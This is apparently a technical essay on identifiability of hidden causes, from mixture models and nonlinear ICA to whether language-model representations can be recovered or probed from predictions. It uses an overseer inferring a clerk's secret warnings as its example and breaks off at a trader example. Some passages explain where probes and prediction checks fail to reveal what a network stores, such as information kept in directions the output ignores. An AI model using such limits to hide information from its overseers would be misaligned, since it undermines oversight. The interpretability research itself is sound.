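The number of trials per unit can matter more than the total number of trials. *Mixtures of Experts Models* compares two simulated data sets of 500 yes-or-no trials each, drawn from two types of unit with success rates of 0.269 and 0.818. The estimates clustered around the true rates when there were 100 units with five trials each, but spread out along a curve of values that fit equally well when there were 250 units with two trials each.

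The third decision is enough only if the overseer already knows that there are two types. If there could be three, the rule requires five decisions. No number of decisions can resolve the earlier ambiguity between warnings and shoddy invoices, because that ambiguity is about labels.

Identifying the types takes fewer repeated observations when each observation is more detailed. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022) reports that three observations per group are enough for any number of types if the types' distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. Yes-or-no decisions cannot meet this condition with more than two types, but the clerk's written comments might.

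### A habit that looks like a trait

Some ambiguities remain no matter how many decisions we observe. The report's second clerk was a rather contrived example: he had no warnings and copied past decisions according to a formula. The Pólya urn shows that an ordinary habit can also create such an ambiguity.

Suppose that, for each vendor, one clerk has a fixed propensity to reject its invoices, and these propensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A second clerk has no opinion about any vendor, but keeps a jar for each one that starts with one red and one green token. For each invoice, this clerk draws a token at random from the vendor's jar, rejects the invoice if the token is red and approves it if the token is green. The clerk then returns the token with another of the same colour, which makes the same decision more likely on that vendor's next invoice.

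The probability of two rejections in a row is 1/3 for both clerks. For the clerk with the jar it is 1/2 × 2/3, and for the clerk with fixed propensities it is the average of p² for p between 0 and 1. In general, after r rejections in n decisions, the next decision is a rejection with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2) for both clerks. Their logs therefore have the same distribution at every length, although a hidden trait drives only one clerk's decisions.

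De Finetti's theorem explains why this is so common. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it does not change its probability. The theorem shows that any infinite exchangeable sequence has the same distribution as draws that are independent given a hidden, fixed parameter. An analyst who finds that only the count of past rejections matters can therefore describe the clerk as having a fixed propensity, whether or not the clerk has one.

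An intervention on an early decision can distinguish these two clerks, as the manager's order did for the earlier pair. When a clerk is ordered to reject a randomly chosen vendor's first invoice, the probability that the clerk rejects the second is still 1/2 if propensities are fixed, but 2/3 if the clerk adds a red token.

*Do Finetti* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general theory for sequences with fixed hidden parameters, and proves that intervening at one position leaves the distribution at other positions unchanged. It also describes a more elaborate urn in which someone secretly swaps a ball after it leaves the urn. The experimenter then adds new balls based on the replacement, so the swap changes later draws.

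The manager's test is harder to interpret with real people. A clerk with a habit might not count an ordered rejection as their own decision, so their later decisions would not change and they would appear to have a fixed propensity. A clerk who does have a fixed propensity might take the order as a hint that something is wrong with the vendor, reject more often as a result, and appear to have a habit. Economists face the same problem with unemployment. People who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work later, which could be because of lasting differences between people or because unemployment itself harms their prospects, and the two explanations call for different policies.

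### Why independence does not pin down the factors

People differ in many ways at once, often by degrees. Independent component analysis (ICA) is used to estimate several of these differences as separate factors, on the assumption that the factors are statistically independent. In nonlinear ICA, the function that turns factors into observations can be any smooth invertible function, such as one a neural network might represent.

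Suppose a clerk's work depends on caution, z₁, and skill, z₂, which are independent standard normal variables. Now define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and standard normal, so, as in factor analysis, they explain the data as well as caution and skill do.

In a linear model, the data determine independent factors up to order and scale if at most one of them is normally distributed. This no longer holds when f is flexible. We can convert any two independent continuous factors to standard normal variables by matching percentiles, rotate the pair, and convert the results back to the original distributions. The new factors are still independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, but each is a mixture of both old factors. A linear model would exclude them because the conversions are nonlinear, but a neural network can absorb the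 conversions into f.

Moran and Aragam trace the impossibility result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen in 1999. Locatello and colleagues emphasised it again in 2019, when many machine learning researchers hoped to obtain "disentangled" representations, with one meaningful factor per coordinate, by training the coordinates to be statistically independent. The result means that the fit to the data gives no reason to believe an algorithm has found caution and skill, although on a particular data set it may have.

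Most positive results also assume that f is invertible, so that a full observation determines the factors behind it. This is a strong assumption for behaviour, because a log of three decisions does not determine whether there was a warning. The data can still identify the model without determining the hidden value for one person. Three decisions per vendor, over enough vendors, identify the 20% share and both rejection rates exactly, but leave it uncertain which vendors had warnings.

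### What restores identifiability

Causal representation learning has produced many conditions under which hidden factors are identifiable. They fall into a few families.

| Condition | Main assumption | Ambiguity that remains | Data about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary variable | An observed variable shifts the distributions of the factors | Linear mixing, or order and scale under stronger conditions | Age, job grade, country |
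| Interventions | Outside changes act on one factor at a time | Order and scale | Randomised information, some policy changes |
| Paired samples | One factor changes while everything else stays the same | Order and scale | A person before and after an event |
| Multiple views | Several observations share some factors | Mixing among the shared factors | Reports from several observers |
| Time structure | Factors depend on their past, or their distributions drift | From linear mixing to order and scale | Diaries, panel surveys, logs |
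| Sparsity | Each factor affects its own pattern of measurements | Order and scale | Questionnaires |
| Discrete causes | Finitely many hidden values and enough measurements | Labels | Skills tests, diagnoses |

"Scale" here includes any invertible stretching, unless a theorem says otherwise.

### Groups that differ

Nothing in the data distinguishes the rotated factors u and v from caution and skill. Suppose we also know which clerks are trainees. Caution and skill both have variance 1 among experienced clerks, but among trainees skill has variance 4 and caution still has variance 1. Then u and v are independent among experienced clerks but have covariance (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 among trainees. Requiring the factors to be independent within each group therefore rules out u and v.

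*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) develops this idea for deep generative models. The observed variable, called an auxiliary variable, must change the factors' distributions in enough different ways, and the factors must be independent given its value. Each factor's distribution must also belong to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distribution. According to Moran and Aragam, these conditions identify the factors up to a linear transformation. If the family is rich enough, they identify the factors up to reordering and a separate transformation of each factor.

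Data on age, occupation or country are easy to get, but the other requirements are less plausible. The hidden factors must be independent of each other among people with the same value of the auxiliary variable, yet confidence and skill are probably correlated even among people of the same age and job. The auxiliary variable must also affect behaviour only through the hidden factors, but age affects vocabulary directly. A model of writing that ignored this might wrongly represent a generation's slang as a personality trait.

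In an Irish election poll, the number of hidden voting blocs identified depended on that second requirement. *Mixtures of Experts Models* describes the poll, in which 1,083 voters ranked the candidates a month before the 1997 presidential election. The best model by a standard criterion had four blocs and used age and satisfaction with the government to predict which bloc a voter belonged to. When age could also affect preferences within a bloc, the best model had three.

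A yes-or-no covariate may also vary too little to identify its effect in each hidden group. *Mixtures of Experts Models* gives an example with two equally common hidden groups and a measured outcome that depends on gender. In one group the average outcome is 2 for women and 4 for men, and in the other it is 1 for women and −1 for men. The data would look the same if the averages were 2 for women and −1 for men in one group, and 1 for women and 4 for men in the other, so the analyst cannot tell which pairing is right. If the covariate were time instead of gender, and each group followed a linear trend, a third period would distinguish the two explanations, because one predicts averages of 6 and −3 and the other predicts −4 and 7. If the same people were followed over time, two periods would be enough, because we would see whether the group that started at 2 went to 4 or to −1.

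### Changing one hidden cause at a time

A mail outage would solve the two-decision problem in the clerk's office. Suppose no warnings reach the clerk for a month, and nothing else changes. The rejection rate for new vendors that month is 0.1, which is the clerk's rate without a warning. Of the explanations that fit two decisions per vendor, only the one with a 20% share and a rate of 0.9 after a warning has a no-warning rate of 0.1. The overseer doesn't need to see any warnings to learn this, but must know that the outage affected nothing else.

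The requirements grow quickly when there are several continuous factors. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) proves one of the most general theorems. It assumes that observations are a smooth invertible function of n hidden factors, which may influence one another in any acyclic pattern. The analyst has ordinary data and two further sets of n environments. Within each set, every factor is the target of exactly one hard intervention, which replaces its usual mechanism with a distribution that does not depend on its causes. A factor's ordinary mechanism and its two replacements must differ almost everywhere. These data identify the causal graph, and they identify the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each. The analyst does not need to know which factor any environment changed, or which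 two environments changed the same one.

For people, the nearest equivalent is an experiment that randomly gives some participants a piece of information. This sets a belief from outside, at least if they accept the information. Replacing the mechanism behind a person's skill seems harder, and replacing the one behind loyalty or ambition harder still. Most policy changes are also less precise than the theorem requires. A new bonus scheme, for example, changes effort but probably also affects stress and honesty.

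Such changes are often soft interventions, which alter how a factor responds to its causes without cutting it off from them. Soft interventions generally identify less than interventions that do cut it off. In one result that Moran and Aragam discuss, soft interventions identify which factors are upstream of which, but recovering the exact graph also requires a sparsity assumption.

Natural variation between groups can sometimes replace deliberate experiments. Guo and colleagues consider many environments in which the mechanisms differ independently. If offices differ in the invoices they receive and, independently, in how clerks respond to them, comparing offices can show that the invoices influence the decisions rather than the reverse. In simulations, two records per environment were enough when there were many environments. But their model assumes there are no hidden common causes within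 a record, so it suits observed invoices and decisions better than secret warnings.

### The same person more than once

In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues (2022) study pairs of observations from before and after a random intervention on at most one hidden factor, with no record of which factor changed. They assume that the factors are real-valued, that each intervention cuts its target off from its causes, and that every factor has some chance of being the target. Under these assumptions, they prove that the pairs determine the hidden factors and their causal graph, up to the order of the factors and a separate transformation of each one. Their method worked on images of a simulated robot arm operating a system of lights.

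The theorem also requires the random influences on all the other factors to stay exactly the same within each pair. Researchers can fix these influences in a simulator but not in a person. A clerk who reviews the same invoice before and after a phone call will do the second review with different attention, a different mood and a memory of the first. So this condition seems unrealistic for most data about people.

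Multiple views of the same person are more promising, such as a teacher's and a parent's descriptions of one child, or two colleagues' correspondence with one clerk. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) shows that factors shared across views are identifiable as a block if the analyst knows which observations share factors and the shared factors can be distinguished from those that vary. Thirty earlier results, including many on interventions and time series, follow from the same general idea that some property of the hidden factors stays constant across known parts of the data. That property need not come from a causal intervention, but learning the causal graph generally requires explicitly causal assumptions.

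In practice, observers' reports have causes in common besides the person they describe. If the teacher and the parent have talked about the child, both reports reflect the child's reputation as well as temperament. The theorem would place temperament and reputation in the same block, and we could not separate them using the two reports alone.

Time series can also help identify hidden factors. Some theorems use changes in the factors' distributions over time, while others assume that each factor depends on only a few factors from the previous step. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes past values as another form of auxiliary variable, which can identify factors up to a linear transformation. This is one of the more practical approaches because repeated records of people are common. The difficulty, as the Pólya urn showed, is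 that past behaviour can affect later behaviour directly, through habit or memory, as well as reveal a hidden trait.

### Questionnaires and discrete causes

Researchers can design a questionnaire so that different questions depend on different traits. In the simplest case, each trait has *anchor* questions that depend on that trait alone. A rotation would make those questions depend on several traits, so the rotated model would no longer fit. Moran and Aragam also describe a weaker requirement, the subset condition, under which, for any two traits, each must affect at least one question that the other does not.

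Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, combine this condition with hidden causes that take only a few values. Consider a mathematics test in which each student has or lacks each of K skills, and each answer depends on some of them. Their main theorem for such binary causes makes these assumptions:

- Every combination of skills occurs with positive probability, and the causal graph among the skills captures exactly their conditional independences.
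- The answers are independent of one another once we know the skills, and follow known types of distribution that meet some regularity conditions.
- Students who have all the skills that a question involves have a higher expected score on it than students who lack any of them. (For other kinds of response, the requirement applies to the underlying linear score.)
- There are two separate sets of K questions, and in each set every skill has its own question that depends on it, perhaps along with other skills. The remaining questions between them involve every skill.
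- No skill affects a set of questions that includes all those affected by another skill.

Then the distribution of answers determines the frequency of every combination of skills, which skills each question involves, and how they affect the answers, up to the names of the skills. Any exceptions form a set of measure zero, so parameters drawn at random would almost surely avoid them. The causal graph is identifiable only up to Markov equivalence, so the distribution can't distinguish between graphs with the same conditional independences. With only two correlated skills, for example, it doesn't determine the direction of the arrow between them.

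The method needs no interventions or auxiliary variables, and the answers can be noisy. It requires at least 2K + 1 questions for K binary causes, so a single cause requires three, the same number as for the clerk. Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to educational assessment data and recovered factors that matched recognised concepts in the subject.

Of these conditions, this one probably fits existing data about people best, because test designers can choose the questions. But its assumptions can fail. One question may give away the answer to another, and a respondent who wants a particular result may answer based on that aim as well as on skill. A skill that varies by degrees may also not divide people neatly into those who have it and those who lack it.

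Sometimes an overseer needs only the factors that affect a particular task. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* that these factors can be identified as a block without interventions or a particular functional form. The tasks must be observed, the observations must determine the hidden state, and the factors' effects on the tasks must vary enough. The learned model must also be sparse, with no more links between factors and tasks than the true process has. Without that restriction, the model is guaranteed only to use at least as many factors for a task as the true process does, and it may mix in irrelevant ones. In an example with pictures of cats, a model without a sparsity penalty changed the cat's colour along with its hat or glasses.

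Such a result could separate the parts of the clerk's state that affect invoice approvals from those that affect only other work. It would not separate a warning from a bad mood if both affect approvals. It also assumes that the records determine the clerk's state, an assumption that fails when only traces of a warning are available.

### What an unknown scale leaves open

If the data identify anxiety up to an elementwise transformation, we can tell whether two people have the same anxiety, but not how large the difference is if they don't. Whether average anxiety rises or falls can then depend on the scale we choose, even among scales that rank everyone in the same order. For example, suppose a training course lowers anxiety from 4 to 3 for half of the clerks and raises it from 1 to 1.5 for the rest. Average anxiety falls by 0.25 on this scale, but rises by about 0.06 if we take natural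 logarithms.

*The third pillar of causal analysis* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between identifying a factor and measuring it well enough to answer a particular causal question. When the treatment or the outcome is hidden, an unknown nonlinear scale generally makes it impossible to estimate an average treatment effect. The unknown scale doesn't matter when the hidden factor is a confounder that the analyst only wants to adjust for, because people with equal values remain equal on any invertible scale. Invertible rescaling also leaves mutual information unchanged.

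They also warn against using predictive accuracy to judge whether a method has found the right factor. If caution and anxiety correlate at 0.8, a perfect measure of caution explains 64% of the variance in anxiety without measuring anything specific to anxiety. A good match between a learned factor and a questionnaire score may therefore show only that the factor is related to the trait the score is named after.

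In *Learning Hidden Causal Factors from Psychometrics Data Using Distributional Information*, Legaspi, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied their method to psychological survey data on personality, teacher burnout and multitasking. They report hidden causal factors that interact in intricate ways, and suggest a new way to score such surveys based on the strength of the learned causal relations. They say their findings still need confirmatory studies. For burnout, randomly changing teachers' workloads would be a more direct test than another survey, since it could show whether the other factors respond as the learned graph predicts.

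## From equal predictions to equal internal representations

Behavioural data that identify a hidden cause may not determine how a network that predicts the behaviour represents that cause. An overseer who finds something inside one trained network would like to know whether every other network that predicts equally well also contains it.

### Information that the output ignores

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) splits a predictor into a representation, which turns the input into an internal vector, and a head, which turns that vector into an output. The predictions depend only on the two combined. A property of the representation can therefore be identified from the predictions only if it holds for every allowed combination of representation and head that produces those predictions.

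Many properties fail this test. We can take any network, append extra information to its representation, and extend the head so that it ignores the addition. The predictions stay the same for every input, but a probe may now extract information that the original representation lacked. Suppose the clerk's predictor reads the mailbox where warnings arrive. The sender's name makes no difference to the clerk's decisions, so a network can keep or drop the name without losing accuracy. An overseer who tests only predictions cannot tell whether a network kept it.

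An overseer can more safely expect a model to represent information that its output depends on, because every perfect predictor needs that information. The format can still differ between networks, so a linear probe might work on one and fail on another. Sevetlidis's argument allows any kind of output head, but language models have a particular kind, which constrains the representation further.

### What a softmax output fixes

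A language model's last step is a softmax:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here f(x), a vector of d numbers, is the final-layer representation of the context x, and g(y) is a learned vector for the token y. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) showed that the representations in models of this form are identifiable up to a linear transformation.

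Choose a reference token y₀. The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·g₀(y), where g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀)

Suppose a second network, with f̃ and g̃, gives the same probabilities for every context and token. The left-hand side is then the same for both networks, so

f(x)·g₀(y) = f̃(x)·g̃₀(y)

Now take d tokens, and let their vectors g₀(y) be the columns of a matrix L, with L̃ the matching matrix for the second network. The d equations become Lᵀf(x) = L̃ᵀf̃(x). If L is invertible, then

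f(x) = A f̃(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̃ᵀ

The matrix A is the same for every context. It is invertible if the vectors f(x) span all d dimensions, because a matrix of lower rank could not produce them all.

The two requirements on the token vectors and the context vectors make up the *diversity condition*, which is easy to meet in a large language model. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens but only on the order of a thousand dimensions (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*).

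For example, suppose the clerk can also refer an invoice to a manager. There are now three tokens, enough for two dimensions. Let "approve" be the reference token, and use powers of 2 instead of exponentials to keep the numbers simple. The clerk rejects vendor 1's invoices with probability 1/2, and approves or refers them with probability 1/4 each. The clerk refers vendor 2's invoices with probability 1/2, and approves or rejects them with probability 1/4 each.

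| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| g₀(reject) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| g₀(refer) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| f for vendor 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| f for vendor 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Both networks give the right probabilities. For vendor 1, for example, the dot product with g₀(reject) is 1 in each, so a rejection is twice as likely as an approval. But the angle between the two vendors' vectors is 90° in one network and 135° in the other, so angles and distances can differ between networks that make the same predictions. If a linear probe can read something from one network, a linear probe with different weights can read it from the other.

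### When the output uses only part of the representation

If the clerk can only approve or reject, the forecast is a single number, and a two-dimensional representation has one more dimension than the forecast needs. With g₀(reject) = (1, 0), the second coordinate of f(x) never affects the forecast. One network could store the sender's name in that coordinate while another stores nothing there, and no invertible linear map would relate their representations. The diversity condition fails because one token vector cannot span two dimensions.

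*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to such cases. Any part of f(x) that is perpendicular to every g₀(y) drops out of the dot product, as does any part of g₀(y) that is perpendicular to every f(x). The paper proves that two networks make the same predictions exactly when invertible linear maps relate the remaining parts and preserve the dot products. The parts that drop out can differ arbitrarily.

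The number of dimensions that remain, called the effective complexity, is the same in all networks that make the same predictions, even if they have different widths. For the clerk with two options it is 1, and the remaining dimension is the log-odds of a rejection, up to a scale factor. The final layer of every perfect softmax predictor must hold these log-odds linearly, though an earlier layer might instead store the difference between rejections and approvals or the probability of a warning.

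### Linear properties that all equivalent models share

Researchers often find that a language model represents a concept linearly, so a linear probe can detect, for instance, whether a text is in English. Marconato and colleagues asked when such a finding about one model also holds for every model with the same predictions.

Marconato and colleagues consider a context followed by a question, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model is linear with respect to this question if its representation of the context and question together is a linear function of its representation of the context alone, plus a constant, at least in the directions that distinguish the possible answers. A linear probe on the context's representation can then reproduce the probabilities that the model would give to "yes" and "no" if the question followed. They prove that if the directions involved lie within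 the part of the representation that affects the output, either all equivalent models have this property or none do. This is because equivalent models differ in that part only by an invertible linear map, and composing linear maps gives another linear map.

In the clerk's office, the question could be "Has the clerk had a warning about this vendor?" If a linear probe on the log reproduces one model's answer, a linear probe will do so in every equivalent model. The probe recovers the answer the model would give, which may be wrong. The theorem doesn't cover anything in the ignored directions, such as the sender's name.

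Some familiar linear patterns are less robust. In many models, the difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". In another model with the same predictions, these differences are guaranteed to be parallel only after we discard the ignored parts.

### From agreement between networks to the true latents

Two networks can learn equivalent representations without either one matching the hidden causes. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two properties. A representation is *statistically* identifiable if retraining gives the same representation up to a simple transformation, and *structurally* identifiable if it matches an unobserved part of the process that generated the data. The theorems so far establish statistical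 identifiability.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, aim for a structural result. They assume that a set of discrete hidden concepts, c, generates both the context and the next token:

p(x, y) = Σ_c p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c)

The concepts can influence one another in any acyclic pattern, but the next token must be independent of the context once we know c. The clerk's office fits this model, with the warning as c. Their theorem is that, under further conditions,

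f(x) ≈ A log p(c | x) + k

where log p(c | x) is a list with one entry for each possible combination of concepts, A is a matrix and k is a constant vector. The final layer would then hold a linear mixture of the log-probabilities in an ideal observer's belief state.

To derive this, start from a perfect predictor, for which log p(y | x) = log Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x). The logarithm of a sum is awkward because it isn't linear in log p(c | x). Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound that is linear, since the logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms. With weights p(c | y),

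log p(y | x) ≥ Σ_c p(c | y) log [p(y | c) p(c | x) / p(c | y)]

If we treat this as an equality, log p(y | x) is a weighted sum of the entries of log p(c | x), plus a term that doesn't depend on the context. We can then subtract the equation for the reference token, stack the equations for d other tokens and invert Lᵀ, as before. The diversity condition on the token vectors guarantees that Lᵀ is invertible. This gives A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹D, where the entries of D are the differences p(c | y) − p(c | y₀).

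The matrix A can lose information. Liu and colleagues described it as invertible in an earlier version of the paper, but A cannot be invertible if it covers every combination of concepts, because each row of D sums to zero. The current version drops the claim. In practice A also has to compress heavily, because 30 yes-or-no concepts have over a billion combinations and f(x) has only a few thousand entries.

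### How good the approximation is

According to the earlier version, the approximation is tightest when the context nearly determines the concepts. One combination c\* then accounts for almost all of the sum, so the logarithm of the sum is close to the logarithm of that one term, and the two sides of the inequality are nearly equal. The approximation is looser when p(c | x) is spread over many combinations.

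But this argument also assumes that p(c\* | y) is close to 1, meaning that the next token alone points to the same combination. The current version instead gives the error explicitly. By Bayes' rule, every c satisfies

log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y)

Averaging over c with weights p(c | y) gives the linear approximation plus one leftover term, the average of log p(c | x, y). The approximation is good if this term barely differs between tokens. To keep the difference small, Liu and colleagues assume that the context and next token together nearly determine c, that p(c | y) varies little between the chosen tokens, and that swapping these tokens barely changes p(c | x, y).

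The last assumption is stronger than it looks. If it holds for every c, the ratio p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x) must be close to p(y | c)/p(y₀ | c), which doesn't depend on the context. The ratios that f(x) encodes can then vary only slightly between contexts, so a small approximation error may not be small compared with that variation.

Hidden causes of behaviour often fail to meet the theorem's conditions. After one rejection, the probability that the clerk has had a warning is only 69%, so the context leaves substantial doubt. The next decision is also strong evidence, since the odds of a warning are 81 times higher after a rejection than after an approval. Because the perfect predictor's final layer must hold the log-odds of a rejection, we can check directly whether these are linear in the log-odds of a warning.

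| Rejections minus approvals | Log-odds of a warning | Log-odds of a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.58 | −1.98 |
| 0 | −1.39 | −1.05 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 3.01 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 5.21 | 2.15 |

Each extra rejection raises the log-odds of a warning by 2.20. It raises the log-odds of another rejection by 0.93, 1.68, 1.20 and then 0.32, and those log-odds can never exceed 2.20 because the clerk rejects at most 90% of a vendor's invoices. The relationship between the two log-odds is therefore curved, and flattest where the log leaves almost no doubt about the warning. An informative context is not enough to make it linear. A probe could still recover the log-odds of a warning from this layer, but it would have to be nonlinear.

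The formula is exact when the next token names the hidden cause. Suppose any log may continue with the note "warned" or "not warned", and notes are equally common for warned and unwarned vendors. The ratio of the two notes' probabilities is then the odds of a warning, so the final layer must hold the log-odds of a warning linearly. The common cause in Mohammadpour and Franke's experiment also appeared as a token. This suggests that language models are more likely to linearly represent causes that people often mention, such as anger, than causes that people keep quiet about.

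### Experiments on simulated data and language models

Liu and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with binary concepts linked by random graphs. They trained a model to predict one observed variable from the others, then used a linear classifier to recover the concepts from its representation. With the number of concepts fixed, accuracy rose as they added observed variables, which leave less doubt about the concepts, and this held for both denser and sparser graphs. The result fits the theory, although the extra information alone should also raise accuracy.

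Real text has no list of true concepts to compare with, so they tested a consequence of the theorem on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 model families. They used 27 counterfactual pairs, each differing in one binary concept. For each pair, they calculated the difference between the two representations and trained a linear classifier to detect the concept. If the theorem holds, each classifier's weights should align with the difference for its own concept and not with the others. The matrix of dot products between the weights and the differences was close to the identity matrix, as expected.

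This is fairly weak evidence. A classifier that learns to separate two groups of representations will tend to have weights along the difference between them, whatever the representations contain. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also usually close to perpendicular. Finally, the text almost completely determines concepts such as the gender of "king" or "queen", so they are a poor guide to beliefs or aims that leave only traces in the text.

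### Separating individual concepts

Many hidden causes, such as skill and anxiety, vary by degrees, so they don't fit very naturally into a theory of discrete concepts. According to Liu and colleagues, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) model concepts as continuous linear vectors instead, but they also treat the observed text as continuous and assume that the mapping from concepts to text is invertible. The clerk's logs don't meet the invertibility assumption, so the continuous theory doesn't apply to the trace-only case. The discrete theory does apply, but its error may be large.

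Even if f(x) is a linear mixture of log-probabilities, an overseer has to unmix it to read one concept. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this in *Concept Component Analysis*. They first derive a version of the theorem with a separate log-probability for each concept instead of one for each combination of concepts, assuming that the context leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts. Unmixing still has many solutions, because only f(x) is known and both the matrix and the log-probabilities have to be estimated. The ambiguity is worse if there are more concepts than dimensions in f(x).

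To choose between solutions, they assume only a few concepts are active in any context. They impose this sparsity on the probabilities, not on their logarithms, because a log-probability of zero means the concept is certainly present. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting activations into interpretable features, impose sparsity on the features directly.

On five small language models, features from the best version of the method had a correlation of about 0.70 to 0.80 with estimates from supervised classifiers, compared with about 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. These correlations come from the same 27 counterfactual pairs, and the supervised classifiers estimate the true log-probabilities only if the theorem holds. The correlations are evidence that the method finds roughly what a supervised probe finds, for concepts that are easy to read from the text. With few labelled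 examples, classifiers that used the method's features also tended to do better across 113 datasets, but the differences were not statistically significant.

### States that drift where the output is blind

Some recent language models feed their hidden state back into the network for several steps without writing a token. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, shows that good token predictions in such models don't guarantee how the hidden state behaves. Suppose one part of the state is sufficient for predicting the next token, and the output ignores the other part, which takes a random step each time. Token predictions can be perfect, but if we predict the hidden state several steps ahead by repeatedly applying the natural one-step rule, the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of steps.

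Conversely, a hidden state that never changes is perfectly predictable but reduces the token forecasts to base rates. In the clerk's office, every vendor would get a forecast of 26%. An overseer therefore can't infer from a model's token loss that its hidden state is stable, or from a predictable hidden state that it contains anything useful.

### Nearly equal predictions

The theorems about equal predictions require exact equality, which real networks never quite reach. Marconato and colleagues note that a softmax gives every token a positive probability, while some sequences never occur in real text, so a model of this form may not be able to match the data exactly.

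Nielsen and colleagues prove that two networks can make nearly equal predictions even though their representations are far from linearly related. They measure the difference in predictions by the KL divergence, the average extra log loss from using one network's probabilities when the other's are correct. For any positive bound on this divergence, however small, they construct two such networks that stay within it. In one series of examples, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the average correlation between the best-matched directions of the two representations stayed at or below 0.001. Linearly equivalent networks would have a correlation of 1.

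Rare tokens make this possible. Suppose one network gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion. This difference adds less than 0.00001 bits to the KL divergence, but it changes the token's odds by a factor of a thousand. The derivation recovers f(x) from the logarithms of such odds, which training hardly constrains.

Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Two models of the same design had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the cluster for trucks was between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. The correlation between their representations was 0.55. This experiment shows that equal performance is a poor sign of equal representations. It doesn't show that nearly equal predictions are also a poor sign, because the two models'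 predictions differed considerably, with a KL divergence of about 1.1.

Closeness does guarantee similar representations under a different measure of distance, which compares log-probabilities without weighting them by how likely each token is, so rare tokens count as much as common ones. If two networks are within ε on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2dε, where d is the number of dimensions. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2d), which is 1/4,000 for a representation with 2,000 dimensions. The CIFAR-10 networks were not close enough for it to apply. In a toy classification task, wider networks tended to be closer on this measure and to have more similar representations.

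A model can also predict almost perfectly and still be wrong about how common a hidden cause is. *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* (Cai and Shi, 2026) studies models that fill in missing parts of a sequence. If the visible part nearly always reveals which of two types the sequence belongs to, the types' overall shares hardly affect the predictions. Cai and Shi prove that, in this case, the loss from getting the shares wrong shrinks exponentially as the visible part grows.

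The same happens in the clerk example. Suppose a predictor has both rejection rates right but puts the share of vendors with warnings at 40% instead of 20%. This error adds 0.08 bits to its loss on a vendor's first invoice, but only about 0.0001 bits on the eleventh, because the first ten decisions almost always show whether the vendor had a warning. Cai and Shi's remedy is to sometimes hide nearly all of the input. Next-token training does this automatically at the start of each log, but if most logs are long, those early predictions contribute little to the total loss.

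### Earlier layers and real training runs

Overseers often probe a network's middle layers, where the softmax argument doesn't apply. Nelson and colleagues prove that if the network's outputs are identifiable, and its later layers approximately preserve distances between a middle layer's vectors, then independently trained networks have nearly the same representation at that layer, up to rotation, reflection and shifting. The less the later layers stretch or squeeze distances, the closer the match.

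This assumption rules out the case that would worry an overseer most, in which the later layers ignore the sender's name. Two inputs that differ only in the name then have different vectors at the middle layer but the same output, so the distance between them shrinks to zero. The theorem therefore applies only if the network discards almost nothing after the middle layer. Nelson and colleagues say the assumption is hard to test directly, although some common training techniques push networks towards it.

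The theorems also assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Roeder and colleagues found that representations became closer to linearly equivalent as they increased dataset size and model capacity. Nelson and colleagues compared two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average distance between matching representations was 13% of the diameter of the representation space after the best linear transformation, 15% after the best rotation and rescaling, and 22% after only reordering the coordinates. A probe direction found in one copy would therefore probably carry over to the other if the feature has a large effect on the representation. For a feature with a small effect, such as a hidden cause that changes the forecasts only slightly, this average error could be larger than the signal.

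## Private observations, beliefs and preferences as hidden causes

So far the model has only predicted people's actions, but many such models also act in people's place, as a language model does when it writes an answer. An action the model produces is not evidence of what a person knew, even if the same action would have been good evidence had the person taken it. Beliefs and preferences are also hard to infer because they affect behaviour only in combination, so behaviour may not be enough to tell them apart. And the people who judge a model's work act on their own beliefs, which may be wrong.

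### A trader's private information

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an expert trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, perhaps from intuition or a private source. She buys before a rise, sells before a fall, and always makes a profit. Suppose rises and falls are equally common, and a model learns from records that show her trades and their results but not what she knew.

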